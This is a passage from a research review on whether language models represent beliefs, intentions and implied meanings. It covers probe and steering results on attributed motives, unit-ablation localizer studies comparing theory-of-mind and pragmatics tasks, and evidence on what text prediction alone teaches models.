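| Duty | 0.69 | 1.18 | 0.66 | 1.26 |
| Concern for others | 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.08 | 0.75 |
| Self-interest | −0.11 | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| Wish to harm | 0.10 | −0.02 | 0.16 | 0.01 |

For self-interest and harm, the differences between probe and rating were not statistically significant. Wu and Shi conclude that the model barely represents a suspicion of malice, rather than representing one and leaving it out of its ratings. For duty and concern, they conclude that the model's ratings express more than its activations represent. This is the reverse of the gap Kwon found, where the probe detects an intention that the reply does not reflect.

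The conclusion about malice is well supported. When an added sentence gave Bauer a reason to resent the colleague, the probe's reading rose by 0.24 and the rating by 0.20. In a similar story about an insurance employee, people who explained the behaviour in their own words mentioned a wish to harm in 8.5 to 16.3% of answers, while Gemma did so in at most 1%. When the story included a sentence about a grudge, Gemma mentioned a wish to harm in 55 to 93% of answers.

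Steering could bring the rating for each motive to the human average, but it also changed the ratings for the other motives. Steering towards malice, for example, also raised the ratings for self-interest and even for concern for others. The directions therefore do not control the four motives independently.

The probes also missed some motives that the story only implied. A sentence about the two doctors competing for a position raised the model's self-interest rating by 0.50 but the probe's reading by only 0.03, so the model had evidently detected a motive that the probe missed. A rating above the probe's reading can therefore result from a weakness in the probe as well as from exaggeration by the model.

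There is evidence apart from the probe that the model exaggerates duty. It rated duty higher in the original story, which never mentions it, than in the training texts that state it outright. Its ratings for concern for others stayed below that level, so the evidence of exaggeration there depends much more on the probe. But a sentence about Bauer's patients raised the rating by 0.27 and the probe's reading by only 0.13, which suggests that the probe misses part of this motive too.

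## Do belief tasks and pragmatic tasks use the same parts of a model?

Switching off the units that respond most to stories about minds makes language models worse at both belief tasks and pragmatic tasks. This fits the idea that the two kinds of task use some of the same parts of a model. But switching off other units often lowers performance almost as much, so it is unclear how specific the shared units are to reasoning about minds.

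### Why the two might go together

According to the philosopher Paul Grice, understanding a speaker largely means recognising what the speaker intends. When the teacher says "some of the students passed", a listener can reason that the teacher knows the results, wants to be informative and would have said "all" if everyone had passed, so the teacher must believe that not everyone did. If the teacher has marked only half the papers, "some" no longer suggests "not all". The listener has to keep track of what the teacher knows, much as a reader keeps track of what Noor knows about the milk.

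People may not always reason this way. "Can you make that with oat milk?" is such a common way to make a request that Noor could respond correctly without thinking about the customer's mind.

Some of the evidence for a connection between belief tasks and pragmatic tasks comes from brain imaging. *The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2024) applied a method from that field to language models. According to its summary of the evidence, the brain's theory-of-mind regions, such as the temporo-parietal junction, are distinct from the language network, and people with damage only to their language areas largely keep their theory of mind. Yet the theory-of-mind regions also help people understand sarcasm and other non-literal language. An overlap on a brain scan does not prove that both tasks use the same process, because even a small region contains many neurons.

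*On Emergent Social World Models* sets out two hypotheses about language models: functional integration, in which a model uses largely the same mechanisms for theory of mind and pragmatics, and functional specialisation, in which it uses different ones. A model could also fall anywhere between the two. Probes like Kwon's, which decode a user's wish from the activations, cannot show where a model falls because they do not compare the two kinds of task.

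### From brain regions to units in a model

Neuroscientists find the language network with a localizer. They show people sentences and strings of made-up words, and look for brain areas that respond more to the sentences. AlKhamissi and colleagues did the same with language models, using 240 of each. They treated each number in a layer's output as a unit, so a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer has 131,072 units.

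For each unit, they calculated Welch's t, which compares the difference between two averages with the variation within each set:

t = (x̄₁ − x̄₂) / √(s₁² / n₁ + s₂² / n₂)

Here x̄₁ and x̄₂ are the unit's average activations for the two sets, s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of stimuli. The researchers set the units with the highest t to zero and tested the model again. For comparison, they also zeroed the same number of randomly chosen units.

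This worked well for language. Mistral-7B continued "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog", both intact and with a random 1% of its units ablated. With the top 1% of language units ablated, it produced strings of "fool" instead. Across ten models, ablating just 0.125% of units noticeably lowered scores on language tests.

AlKhamissi and colleagues used ten false-belief stories and ten stories about outdated photographs, maps or signs to find theory-of-mind units. In one belief story, the Garcia family leaves a tied baseball game in the rain and does not know that play later resumed. Only four of ten models did worse on ToMi, a test about objects moved between containers, when the top 1% of units were ablated than when random units were. The researchers selected those four after seeing the results, so the strong effect among them is weaker evidence than it looks.

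The language results also show why a test of integration needs controls. A model that can no longer process language will fail both belief tasks and pragmatic tasks, even if the tasks have nothing else in common.

### Models that are good at one tend to be good at the other

The Tübingen team first scored 48 open models on 22 theory-of-mind datasets and 16 pragmatics datasets. The models came from seven families and had 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The pragmatics datasets covered ten phenomena, including irony, metaphor, indirect requests and implicature. The team counted the option whose tokens had the highest average log-probability as the model's answer.

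Models with higher average accuracy on belief tasks also tended to have higher average accuracy on pragmatic tasks (r = 0.68). This correlation alone is weak evidence that the tasks use the same parts of a model, since larger models tend to be better at most things. The team therefore ran two further analyses.

One analysis controlled for each model's family, size and training, and tested whether accuracy differed between theory of mind and pragmatics tasks. It found no difference, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out a large one. Even equal accuracy would not be strong evidence that the tasks use the same parts of a model, because unrelated tasks can be equally hard.

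The other analysis is more informative. Theory-of-mind scores predicted a model's pragmatics scores better than scores on two language tests did, with model size and training accounted for in both cases. The language tests were BLiMP, which tests whether a model can tell which of two sentences is grammatical, and SNLI, which tests whether it can tell if one sentence follows from another.

General language ability therefore does not fully explain the correlation. But many theory-of-mind and pragmatics questions also share a format, with a short story, a question and several possible answers, so a model that is good at following stories would do well on both. Questions about stories that don't involve mental states or implied meaning would have made a better comparison than grammar.

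### Four ways to find theory-of-mind units

The team then looked inside 20 of the models. They built four sets of localizer stories, called suites, based on material from brain-imaging studies. GPT-5 wrote 100 new stories or questions for each of 14 conditions, 1,400 in total.

| Suite | Target stimuli | Control stimuli |
|---|---|---|
| LatentBeliefs | False beliefs, and wishes that do not match events | Outdated pictures and documents, descriptions of people, descriptions of other things, and mechanical causes |
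| CommunicativeIntent | Ironic and deceitful remarks | Literal and meaningless remarks |
| GameBeliefs | What a player in a money game believes | How much money the player gets |
| MoralIntent | Anna urges a friend onto a ledge she believes is unsafe | Anna steps onto the ledge herself |

The descriptions of people are a useful control because belief stories always involve people, while stories about photographs often do not. A unit could therefore distinguish the two by responding to people rather than to beliefs. Some areas of the human brain could do the same. Lepori, Kay and Tuckute (2026), in *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*, found one group of brain locations tuned to content about people.

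The team selected units in two ways. The simple rule pools all the target stimuli and all the controls, and calculates one t per unit. The stricter, conjunctive rule compares every target set with every control set and keeps the lowest result:

mᵢ = min t(target set j, control set k), over all pairs of j and k

Suppose a unit has a t-value of 6 for false beliefs against photographs but only 0.4 for false beliefs against descriptions of people. The unit might score well under the simple rule, but its conjunctive score is at most 0.4, so it is not selected.

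The published version of the conjunctive rule, however, ranked units by the size of the score and ignored its sign. A unit that responds much more to photographs than to beliefs could have a lowest t of −6 and rank as highly as one with a lowest t of 6. The simple rule also ignored the sign, so under either rule the "theory-of-mind units" can include some that respond more to the controls.

Each localizer selected at most 1% of a model's units. For comparison, the team chose the same number of units whose responses differed least between the two kinds of stimuli. They then set each group to zero in turn and tested the models on tasks where the models had originally done better than chance.

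### What happened without those units

The table shows how much accuracy fell, as estimated by a statistical model across all 20 language models. "Excess" is how much more it fell than after ablating the comparison units. Such statistical models normally use a log-odds scale, on which a loss of 0.25 would lower accuracy from 70% to about 64.5%, and a loss of 0.06 would lower it from 70% to about 68.7%.

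| Localizer | Theory of mind: loss | Excess | Pragmatics: loss | Excess | Language tests: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GameBeliefs | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| LatentBeliefs, simple | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| LatentBeliefs, conjunctive | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| All four suites, simple | 0.22 | −0.05 | 0.29 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| MoralIntent | 0.19 | −0.11 | 0.16 | −0.08 | 0.08 |
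| CommunicativeIntent, simple | 0.14 | −0.05 | 0.23 | −0.05 | 0.03 |
| CommunicativeIntent, conjunctive | 0.08 | −0.12 | 0.16 | −0.13 | 0.03 |
| LatentBeliefs and CommunicativeIntent, conjunctive | 0.14 | −0.04 | 0.21 | −0.10 | 0.04 |
| Overall | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.13 |

The bottom row shows the main result. Ablating the selected units hurt performance on both theory of mind and pragmatics tasks, and hurt both slightly more than ablating the comparison units did. The team calls this suggestive evidence for functional integration.

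However, the excess is small and depends heavily on one localizer, GameBeliefs. The overall figures are close to the averages of the eight rows above them, and without GameBeliefs those averages would fall to about 0.01 for both theory of mind and pragmatics. The two LatentBeliefs localizers also had a positive excess, but the other five did no better than the comparison units on theory of mind.

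GameBeliefs is also hard to interpret. Its target and control items tell the same story and differ only in the question. In one story, Nora means to offer Ben half of €20, but a glitch turns the offer into €1 and Ben rejects it. The target item asks the model to complete "Ben evidently believes that", and the control asks it to complete "Ben will now have". The team recorded activations at the last token before the answer. At that point, the model would be about to produce a clause in the target item and an amount of money in the control. Some of the selected units may reflect this difference rather than Ben's belief.

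The damage may also have extended beyond social tasks. Ablating the GameBeliefs units lowered scores on the language tests too. Across all localizers, the loss on language tests was too uncertain to distinguish from either zero or the loss on pragmatics. Localizers that did more harm to theory of mind and pragmatics generally also did more harm to language.

CommunicativeIntent is the suite closest to pragmatics. If belief tasks and pragmatic tasks use the same parts of the model, ablating the units selected with this suite should impair both. It impaired neither more than ablating the comparison units did, which the team finds puzzling. One possible explanation is that every item asks whether a remark was literal, deceitful, ironic or meaningless, so at the last token, target and control items also differ in which of these words the model is about to choose. The selected units may therefore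 help produce the answer word, which would make them of little use in a belief task such as the story about Noor's milk. They were mostly in the last layers, where activations are closest to the output, which fits this explanation.

### When arithmetic units matter more for beliefs

*Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) had already cast doubt on the method. It studied 11 language models and five models that also process images, with 3 to 90 billion parameters. Its theory-of-mind localizer used ten false-belief and ten false-photograph stories. A second localizer compared 100 hard sums (numbers from 100 to 200) with 100 easy ones (numbers from 1 to 20).

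They ablated the top 1% of units from each localizer, the bottom 1%, and 15 random selections of the same size. The 11 language models then answered false-belief questions from three datasets: ToMi, OpenToM and FanToM. Ablating the theory-of-mind units affected scores no more than ablating the controls did. On all three datasets, ablating the arithmetic units lowered scores more.

The arithmetic localizer also failed on mathematics. Ablating its bottom units did more harm on a test of school and competition problems than ablating its top units. The bottom units are those with the lowest t, so they may respond strongly to easy sums rather than being the least active, as Jamaa and colleagues describe them. In the theory-of-mind localizer, the bottom units may respond strongly to photographs. This makes the bottom units a poor control, but it does not explain why ablating the top units did no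 more harm than ablating random ones.

Jamaa and colleagues did not test pragmatics, so their results do not directly contradict functional integration. The results do raise doubts about whether a localizer finds the right units.

### Why did the two studies get different results?

The studies differ in several ways at once:

| | Jamaa and colleagues | *On Emergent Social World Models* |
|---|---|---|
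| Theory-of-mind stimuli | 10 target, 10 control | 100 per condition |
| Activations | Average over all tokens | Last token before the answer |
| Selection | Highest t | Largest t, positive or negative |
| Comparison units | Random, and lowest t | Smallest difference between conditions |
| Scoring | The letter the model generates | The most probable answer text |

The number of stories could greatly affect which units are selected. Suppose a unit averages 0.8 on belief stories and 0.5 on photograph stories, with a standard deviation of 0.4 in each set. Its expected t is about 0.3 / √(0.016 + 0.016) = 1.7 with ten stories per set, and about 5.3 with 100. Even if no unit in the model distinguished the two sets, 1% of units would have a t above about 2.6 by chance with ten stories per set. With that few stories, the selective unit would usually miss the top 1% because units that scored well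 by chance would rank above it.

More stories are not enough, though. The arithmetic localizer had 100 items per set and still did not find units that were especially important for mathematics. In the Tübingen study, MoralIntent and CommunicativeIntent also had 100 items per condition, and neither identified units that mattered more than the comparison units.

The choice between the simple and conjunctive rules seems to matter little. The Tübingen team found no clear difference in their effects, and about half to two thirds of the selected units were the same. Nobody has directly compared the other selection choices, such as whether to record the last token or average over the whole story. An average includes activity from when the model processes the story, while the last token mostly reflects how it prepares its answer.

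Scoring by letter could hide a real effect or create a false one. A model may correctly infer a character's belief but give the wrong letter, as Mistral did in some of the stories Zhu and colleagues used. But AlKhamissi and colleagues scored answers by probability and still found an effect in only four of ten models, so letter scoring cannot be the whole explanation.

The results may also conflict less than they seem. An average excess of 0.06 is roughly one percentage point. The Tübingen team could detect it by combining 20 models, eight localizers and about 20 datasets per model. Jamaa and colleagues compared 11 models on one dataset at a time and could easily have missed an effect that small.

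All three localizer studies set units to zero, which can do damage unrelated to what the localizer measured. For example, a unit's activation might average 8.3 for belief stories and 8.0 for photograph stories. The localizer selects the unit for the difference of 0.3, but zeroing it removes the whole 8.3. If later layers depend on that activation always being large, performance may drop on every task.

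### Shared machinery or general difficulty?

Performance on belief tasks and pragmatic tasks might also drop together because both are demanding. Hard sums require a model to work out and keep track of more than easy sums do. If the arithmetic units, which respond differently to hard and easy sums, also matter for false beliefs, they may support demanding tasks in general.

The Tübingen team tested this idea on 13 models with two tasks that do not require theory of mind. In one, the models had to say which objects a box contained, and in the other, they had to draw analogies between words or between stories. With most localizers, including GameBeliefs and LatentBeliefs, ablating the selected units harmed performance on the box task more than on theory of mind or pragmatics. The units are therefore not specific to social reasoning. They may help a model keep track of which thing goes with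 which, as lookbacks do.

Performance on the analogies fell less or followed a different pattern. If the units supported any difficult task, it should have fallen similarly. But the team did not match the tasks for difficulty, and a task with many possible answers, like the one about boxes, may be easier to disrupt.

A different method gives better evidence that some units are specific to social tasks. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, compared 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. Instead of contrasting two sets of stories, they wrote pairs of prompts with different right answers. For example, "Ali lauded Wei in front of the class" should lead to the answer that Wei feels proud, while "Ali shamed Wei" should lead to "ashamed". They then estimated each neuron's importance:

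importanceᵢ = (zᵢ − zᵢ′) · ∂L / ∂zᵢ

Here zᵢ and zᵢ′ are the neuron's activations for the two prompts, and L measures the model's preference for the right answer over the other one. A neuron scores highly only if it responds to the change between prompts and the answer depends on the neuron, whereas a localizer checks only whether a unit responds.

For each task, Han and colleagues took the top 0.1% of neurons and used the Jaccard index to measure their overlap with the top neurons for other tasks. They also replaced these neurons' activations with their activations on the other prompt in each pair and measured the effect on other tasks. This replacement avoids the problems of setting activations to zero.

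| Type of task | Overlap with the same type (%) | Overlap with other types (%) | Accuracy lost on the same type (points) | Accuracy lost on other types (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9 | 1.0 | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Arithmetic, logic and code | 14.2 | 3.1 | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7 | 4.7 | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 8.6 | 3.0 | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Social tasks shared more neurons with each other than with arithmetic or physical reasoning, which would be surprising if the neurons only reflected difficulty. The overlap remained informative after Han and colleagues accounted for how similar the prompts were in meaning, which suggests that shared vocabulary does not fully explain it. GPT-2 also represents the meanings of the words, but it could not do the reasoning tasks and did not separate the three kinds of reasoning.

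The social group is still the least unified of the four. An overlap of 8.6% means two social tasks share only about 16% of their top neurons, and the difference in accuracy lost was not statistically significant for social tasks. The group's nine tasks also provide little evidence about false beliefs. Most concern emotions, relationships and norms, and the one on beliefs is about whether someone who sees a candle inside a bakery believes it is there.

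None of the 46 tasks tested pragmatics, but the method could easily include it. The satnav story could have two versions, one where the journey gets an hour longer and one where it gets an hour shorter. If the passenger says "Great, we'll be early" in both, the remark is ironic in the first and sincere in the second. Researchers could then compare the neurons that matter for telling irony from sincerity with those that matter for Noor's belief, and with those that matter for an equally difficult question about the contents of boxes.

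## Does training on text alone produce these representations?

Learning to predict text seems to be enough for a model to track the objects in a story and the wishes and beliefs that are stated outright. The evidence is weaker for beliefs that a reader has to infer, such as Noor's, partly because many of the models in the belief experiments had also been trained to follow instructions. Zhu and colleagues, for example, trained their probes on an instruction-tuned Mistral. Instruction tuning also uses text, but people write or rate the answers, so the model learns from more than ordinary writing.

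### Why predicting text might mean modelling people

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argues that text prediction can lead a model to represent minds. The argument has five steps:

1. People write for a reason. A writer has beliefs and desires, forms an intention to communicate something, and chooses words to carry it out.
2. Writers disagree, so a large collection of text contradicts itself. A single document is mostly consistent, because one person wrote it at one time.
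3. The beginning of a document is therefore evidence about what its writer believes and wants, and that is evidence about what comes next.
4. A model that infers the writer's beliefs and desires can predict the text better, and training rewards better predictions.
5. Neural networks often learn hidden structure that helps them predict, such as grammar, without anyone labelling it for them.

Andreas concludes that models sometimes form rough, partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of a text's writer and of the people it mentions, and that these representations affect what the models write. In symbols, a model could predict the next word w by considering each possible kind of writer a:

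P(w | text so far) = Σₐ P(a | text so far) · P(w | a, text so far)

Suppose a text begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that". Few people believe this, but predicting the next words well depends on what else someone who does would believe.

The equation is true no matter how the writers are divided up, so it doesn't show that a network computes the sum. A network could instead learn the left side directly from patterns of words.

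Andreas illustrated the argument with an invented encyclopedia. Some of its authors believe the propositions in set A, others believe those in set B, and the rest believe both sets. Each article lists ten propositions that its author believes. Andreas trained a small network to predict 10,000 such articles without telling it who wrote them. A linear probe on the network's activations at the fifth token identified the type of author with 98% accuracy. Starting the network from its average state for A-type articles made it write A-type text 89% of the time.

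The 98% is about the highest possible score if the two sets are equally large and don't overlap, and each proposition counts as one token. An author who believes everything would then draw the first five propositions from a single set in one article out of 16, and in those articles nobody could tell that author from an A or B type. A perfect reader would therefore be right 97.9% of the time. But that reader only has to remember whether any propositions from A and any from B have appeared. In such a simple setup, modelling the author is equivalent to keeping track of the words, so the experiment can't show which of them a real model does.

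Andreas also cites a 2017 study of real text, in which Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews. They found a single unit that predicted with 92% accuracy whether a film review was positive or negative. Fixing the unit at a high or low value controlled the tone of the reviews the network wrote. This is good evidence that a network can learn something about a writer's attitude from prediction, though attitude is one of the easiest things to infer from word choice.

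The fourth step is the weakest because it leaves out the size of the reward. Suppose one token in 100,000 depends on a character's false belief, and representing that belief reduces surprisal on that token by one bit (both numbers are invented). The model's average loss would fall by only 0.00001 bits per token. Training would probably produce larger reductions first, and a simple cue might achieve most of this one. The argument is stronger for writers than for characters, because nearly every token has a writer but few depend on a character's false belief.

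### Could patterns of words be enough?

On the rival view, models pass tests of belief and implied meaning by using statistical cues. In stories, "It's cold in here" may often come shortly before someone closes a window. A model could learn that link without representing what the speaker wants.

In *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models*, Hu, Floyd and colleagues (2022) looked for signs of either explanation. They gave seven models multiple-choice questions about seven phenomena: lies, indirect requests, irony, metaphor, jokes, the coherence of two sentences, and replies that break the ordinary rules of conversation. In one item, Leslie asks Jane about the man she was with last night, and Jane answers, "The latte is unbelievable here." The right answer is that Jane doesn't want to talk about him. The wrong answers include a literal reading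 and options that only share words or associations with the story.

The best models of the time, Flan-T5 XL and OpenAI's text-davinci-002, came close to the 374 human participants on some tasks. Text-davinci-002's errors, like people's, were usually literal readings. The models did worst on jokes, irony and broken conversational rules, which all depend on a speaker defying expectations. Text-davinci-002 chose the right punchline only 55% of the time. Removing the story lowered accuracy in a similar pattern for people and models, with the largest drop for irony.

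One result favours the cue explanation. When Hu and colleagues shuffled the words of the story, the best models still did reasonably well on most tasks, although not on metaphor. A reader who needs to know who did what to whom should struggle with a shuffled story. However, the researchers did not test people on the shuffled stories, and they left the question and answer options intact.

The paper leaves two explanations open. Models might have no counterpart to theory of mind and rely on low-level cues, or they might have acquired a rough version of it because text is full of beliefs, emotions and desires. The experiment also provides little evidence about training on text alone, because every model that did well had further training, either on more than 1,500 tasks or with human feedback. GPT-2, the only model trained purely to predict text, did no better than chance, but it was also the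 smallest model.

*Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (2025) gives the cue explanation some further support. Plain training on example answers produced competitive scores on theory-of-mind benchmarks that carried over to other benchmarks. Smaller models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers, also scored well without writing out meaningful reasoning. The benchmarks may therefore not require human-like step-by-step reasoning about minds. But a model could still represent a belief in its activations without writing any reasoning, so these scores do not establish what the models represent.

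### Keeping track of beakers and keys

To represent that a character has missed a change, a model must first keep track of the change. Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, showed early on that models can learn to do this from text. They studied BART and T5, two transformers trained on ordinary text. One set of test texts described the contents of several beakers and then gave instructions to pour, mix or drain them. The other came from a text-based game in which a player explores rooms and picks up objects.

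Li and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict whether statements such as "the chest is empty" were true at the end of a text. They used the activations at the words naming the object. For a beaker, these words came from the opening description, before any pouring. BART and T5 process the whole input in both directions, so later events can affect the activations at earlier words.

The researchers also repeated the test on networks that had missed part of the training. "Fine-tuning" means learning to predict more beaker or game texts, without instructions from users. The table gives the percentage of beakers, or of objects and pairs of objects, for which the probe got every statement right. The last column gives the percentage of game situations that the probe got entirely right.

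| Network | Beakers (%) | Game objects (%) | Whole game situations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5, ordinary text and fine-tuning | 75.5 | 96.9 | 53.8 |
| T5, ordinary text only | 74.1 | 94.3 | 38.9 |
| Fine-tuning only | 62.8 | 81.2 | 14.4 |
| Random weights | 64.9 | 74.5 | 11.3 |
| No network, assuming that nothing changes | 62.7 | 74.1 | 9.7 |

Training on ordinary text made most of the difference. For beakers, a probe on a random network (last row) does almost as well as one on a trained network, because most beakers never change. In the game, the gap between trained and random networks is much wider.

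Li and colleagues then tested whether T5 uses the information. They ran it on one text in which the first beaker is emptied and another in which the second is emptied, then copied the activations for the second beaker from the second run into the first. If T5 uses the information, the patched model should behave as if both beakers were empty, although neither text describes this. Its next instructions fitted that situation 75% of the time, compared with 38% and 29% for the two unpatched runs.

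In the game, the probe could also output "unknown", for example when the player had not yet found out whether a key fits a door. Andreas counts this work as evidence that models represent beliefs. But the texts have only one point of view, so the player knows what the text has revealed and nothing more. The probe therefore can't distinguish a representation of the player's beliefs from a record of the text.

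### How much can exposure to language explain?

Some psychologists think that children learn about beliefs partly from language, including verbs such as "think" and sentences such as "Mary thought that Fred went to the movies". Studying a model that learns only from language is one way to test how much children could learn about beliefs from language alone.

Trott, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?*, wrote 12 new false-belief stories in 16 versions each. In one, Sean puts a book in a box, and Anna moves it to a basket, either while he watches or while he is away. The story ends with "Sean thinks the book is in the" or "Sean goes to get the book from the". The researchers measured the model's preference as

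log-odds = log P(box) − log P(basket)

GPT-3 (text-davinci-002) assigned a higher probability to the right place in 74.5% of cases, while people were right 82.7% of the time. Trott and colleagues then tested whether Sean's knowledge still helped predict people's answers after accounting for the model's log-odds. It did, so people were responding to something that GPT-3's predictions did not capture. The researchers conclude that exposure to language may explain part of the human ability but not all of it.

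The human accuracy figure depends on which participants are included. The researchers kept 613 of 1,156 participants and excluded most of the others for failing questions about where the book really was. Among all participants who named one of the two places, accuracy was 73.1%, slightly below GPT-3's. The exclusions are reasonable, since most of the wrong answers to the check questions named neither place, which suggests that those people had not read the story. Still, part of the gap between people and the model comes from counting only attentive readers.

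The comparison also favors the claim that language alone can produce these representations, because GPT-3 had seen more than 200 billion words, about 2,000 times as many as a ten-year-old has heard. Text-davinci-002 had also been trained to follow instructions. When the models produced the next word themselves, text-davinci-002 scored 73.4% and the base model, davinci, scored 60.4%. The lower figure is the better estimate of what GPT-3 had learned from text alone, although OpenAI disclosed too little about the two models to show that instruction tuning caused the whole difference.

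A larger study, however, found no significant effect of instruction tuning. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, gave the same stories to 41 open-weight models, both base and instruction-tuned. Only 14 responded reliably to what the character knew. The base version of OLMo 2 13B was among the models with the best score, which was again 74.5%. A tenfold increase in parameters was associated with about eight more points of accuracy.

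The 2026 study also measured how strongly the word "thinks" shifts answers towards a false belief, the association that Kouwenhoven and colleagues described. This effect in people fell in the middle of the range for models, so language statistics could explain the human effect. The effect of what the character had seen was larger in people than in any of the 41 models. That fits the idea that an association with a verb is easier to learn from text than how to work out who knows what.

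These results show the limits of the models tested, not the limits of what models can learn from language. Newer models such as GPT-5 pass the classic tests almost perfectly, but they have had a lot of training beyond text prediction, so their success doesn't show what a model can learn from text alone either.

### Heads for stated beliefs

Pythia is more useful here, because its developers trained it only to predict text and released copies from many points in its training. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanist*, used these copies to study how a model handles a stated belief that conflicts with a fact. Mechanist is a system of AI agents that proposes hypotheses about language models, runs the experiments and checks the results. It compared three kinds of question:

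| Question | Prompt | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| World knowledge | "The 2026 World Cup final is held in" | New Jersey |
| Personal belief | "James believes the 2026 World Cup final is held in Los Angeles", followed by "In reality, the final is held in" | New Jersey |
| Attributed belief | The same sentence about James, followed by "James thinks the final is held in" | Los Angeles |

"Personal belief" refers to what the model itself takes to be true, so the correct answer is the true one. Mechanist ranked Pythia-1B's attention heads by how strongly their parameters affected each kind of answer, then set the outputs of the highest-ranked heads to zero. Zeroing one head in layer 4 lowered accuracy on attributed beliefs from 0.86 to 0.34, and zeroing three heads in layers 7, 9 and 12 lowered accuracy on personal beliefs from 0.78 to 0.21. Random heads had little effect, and the model's predictions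 of ordinary text became only slightly worse.

Each question had two possible answers, so 0.34 and 0.21 are well below chance. The model had switched to the other answer rather than become confused. Converting the accuracies into the share of questions that Pythia answered with the stated belief makes this clearer:

| Pythia-1B | Asked about reality (%) | Asked about James (%) | Difference (points) |
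|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 22 | 86 | 64 |
| One head off | 29 | 34 | 5 |
| Three heads off | 79 | 100 | 21 |

Without the head in layer 4, Pythia answered the two questions almost the same way, usually with the fact. Without the other three, it usually repeated "Los Angeles" in answer to either question. The heads therefore affect whether Pythia gives a fact it has learned or a claim it has just read.

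It is less clear that these heads have anything to do with belief. The prompt says what James believes, so the model doesn't have to infer it from what he saw. It can answer the attributed-belief question by finding the earlier sentence that begins almost the same way and copying its ending. A prompt such as "The old programme lists the final in Los Angeles" would test this, because a programme has no beliefs. If the same heads mattered just as much, their role would be to resolve conflicts between the text and known facts.

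The order in which the abilities appear fits the copying explanation. Pythia-1B answered attributed-belief questions well by training step 2,000. Its accuracy on personal beliefs rose more slowly, over the rest of the 143,000 steps. A model that had learned to copy but not yet to resist copying would show this pattern. Switching off each set of heads had a larger effect as the ability it supports improved, so the heads seem to have developed during pretraining, without instruction tuning.

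Rivière and Jones (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, tested Pythia and Olmo2 models on false-belief stories at different points in training. The models scored above chance at inferring characters' beliefs relatively late, and only if they had enough parameters and training text. They generally learned to answer questions about the situation itself earlier and more accurately. Even models that scored above chance did not always represent beliefs coherently. Olmo2 13B's answers about the character who had moved the object, and who therefore always knew where it was, still depended on what the other character knew.

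Wang and colleagues also found attention heads for attributed beliefs in OLMo and Qwen2.5 models. In larger models, answers to personal-belief questions depended on more heads, up to 25. More training does not always make a model answer according to the stated belief. On a separate multiple-choice test, GPT-5.4 answered every question about reality correctly but only 49% of those about a stated belief. The two tests' formats differ too much to show that GPT-5.4's later training caused the failures.

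### Base models and tuned models

The studies that compare models before and after further training seem to disagree:

| Study | Model | Measure | Effect of further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwon | Qwen2.5-3B | Probe for a stated wish | From 0.99 to 1.00 |
| Bortoletto and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | Probe for an inferred belief | 20 points higher |
| Bortoletto and colleagues | Llama-2-70B | Probe for an inferred belief | 5 points higher |
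| Trott and colleagues (2022) | GPT-3 | Answers about an inferred belief | From 60.4% to 73.4% |
| Trott and colleagues (2026) | 41 open models | Answers about an inferred belief | No significant effect |
| Rivière and Jones | Olmo2 | Answers about an inferred belief | Largest gain on false beliefs with an indirect question |

The two 2026 results on answers are compatible. Rivière and Jones found the largest gain where the character has a false belief and the last sentence doesn't mention thinking. An average over all four conditions (true or false belief, with or without a mention of thinking in the last sentence) can hide a gain in one of them or a change in the model's default answer.

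The conflicting probe results are harder to reconcile. Kwon reports that a speaker's intention is already present before instruction tuning, and takes this as support for Andreas's argument. But Kwon tested base models only on the easier task, in which the message states the wish, and used only tuned models for wishes that a reader has to infer. Inferring Noor's belief always requires combining what she saw with the information in the statement. The most likely explanation is that text prediction alone makes stated attitudes easy to read, while inferred ones benefit more from further training, at least in small models. The Mechanist results fit this explanation, since Pythia also handled stated beliefs without tuning.

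Other explanations remain possible. A score of 0.99 leaves almost no room for improvement, so Kwon's test could not have revealed much benefit from tuning. Kwon's models are also newer than Llama-2. Instruction tuning might only make information about Noor easier to find at the last token, where the belief probes read.

Two small experiments would help explain the conflict. Kwon's probe for inferred wishes could be run on the base models, and the base and chat versions of Llama-2-7B could be compared on stories that state Noor's belief. If the gap between the two versions nearly disappeared on those stories, the difference between stated and inferred attitudes would explain the conflict. If the gap stayed at 20 points, the conflict would more likely come from differences between the models or in where the probe reads.

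Neither experiment would isolate the effect of text, because comparing a base model with a tuned one shows only what tuning adds. To find out what text prediction teaches, researchers would have to compare a base model with the same network before training, using beliefs that the story only implies and wordings that the probe has not seen. Li and colleagues made this comparison for beakers and keys. For Noor's belief, a probe on the base model would have to score higher than a probe on the untrained network, and higher than the 75% that a probe can reach using two separate facts.

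Researchers could continue training two copies of a base model for the same number of steps, one on instructions and the other on more ordinary text. Any difference between the copies would come from the instructions rather than the extra training. Researchers would also need to check the original training text for quizzes and worked answers, because a base model can learn from these before instruction tuning.

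A more demanding experiment would train two models on the same collection of text, after removing passages about what people think, want or mistakenly believe from the first model's copy and an equal amount of other material from the second's. If inferred beliefs were harder to read from the first model, while the contents of beakers were equally easy to read from both, the second model would have learned about beliefs from the way people write about minds.

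## How could the findings guide the design of models?

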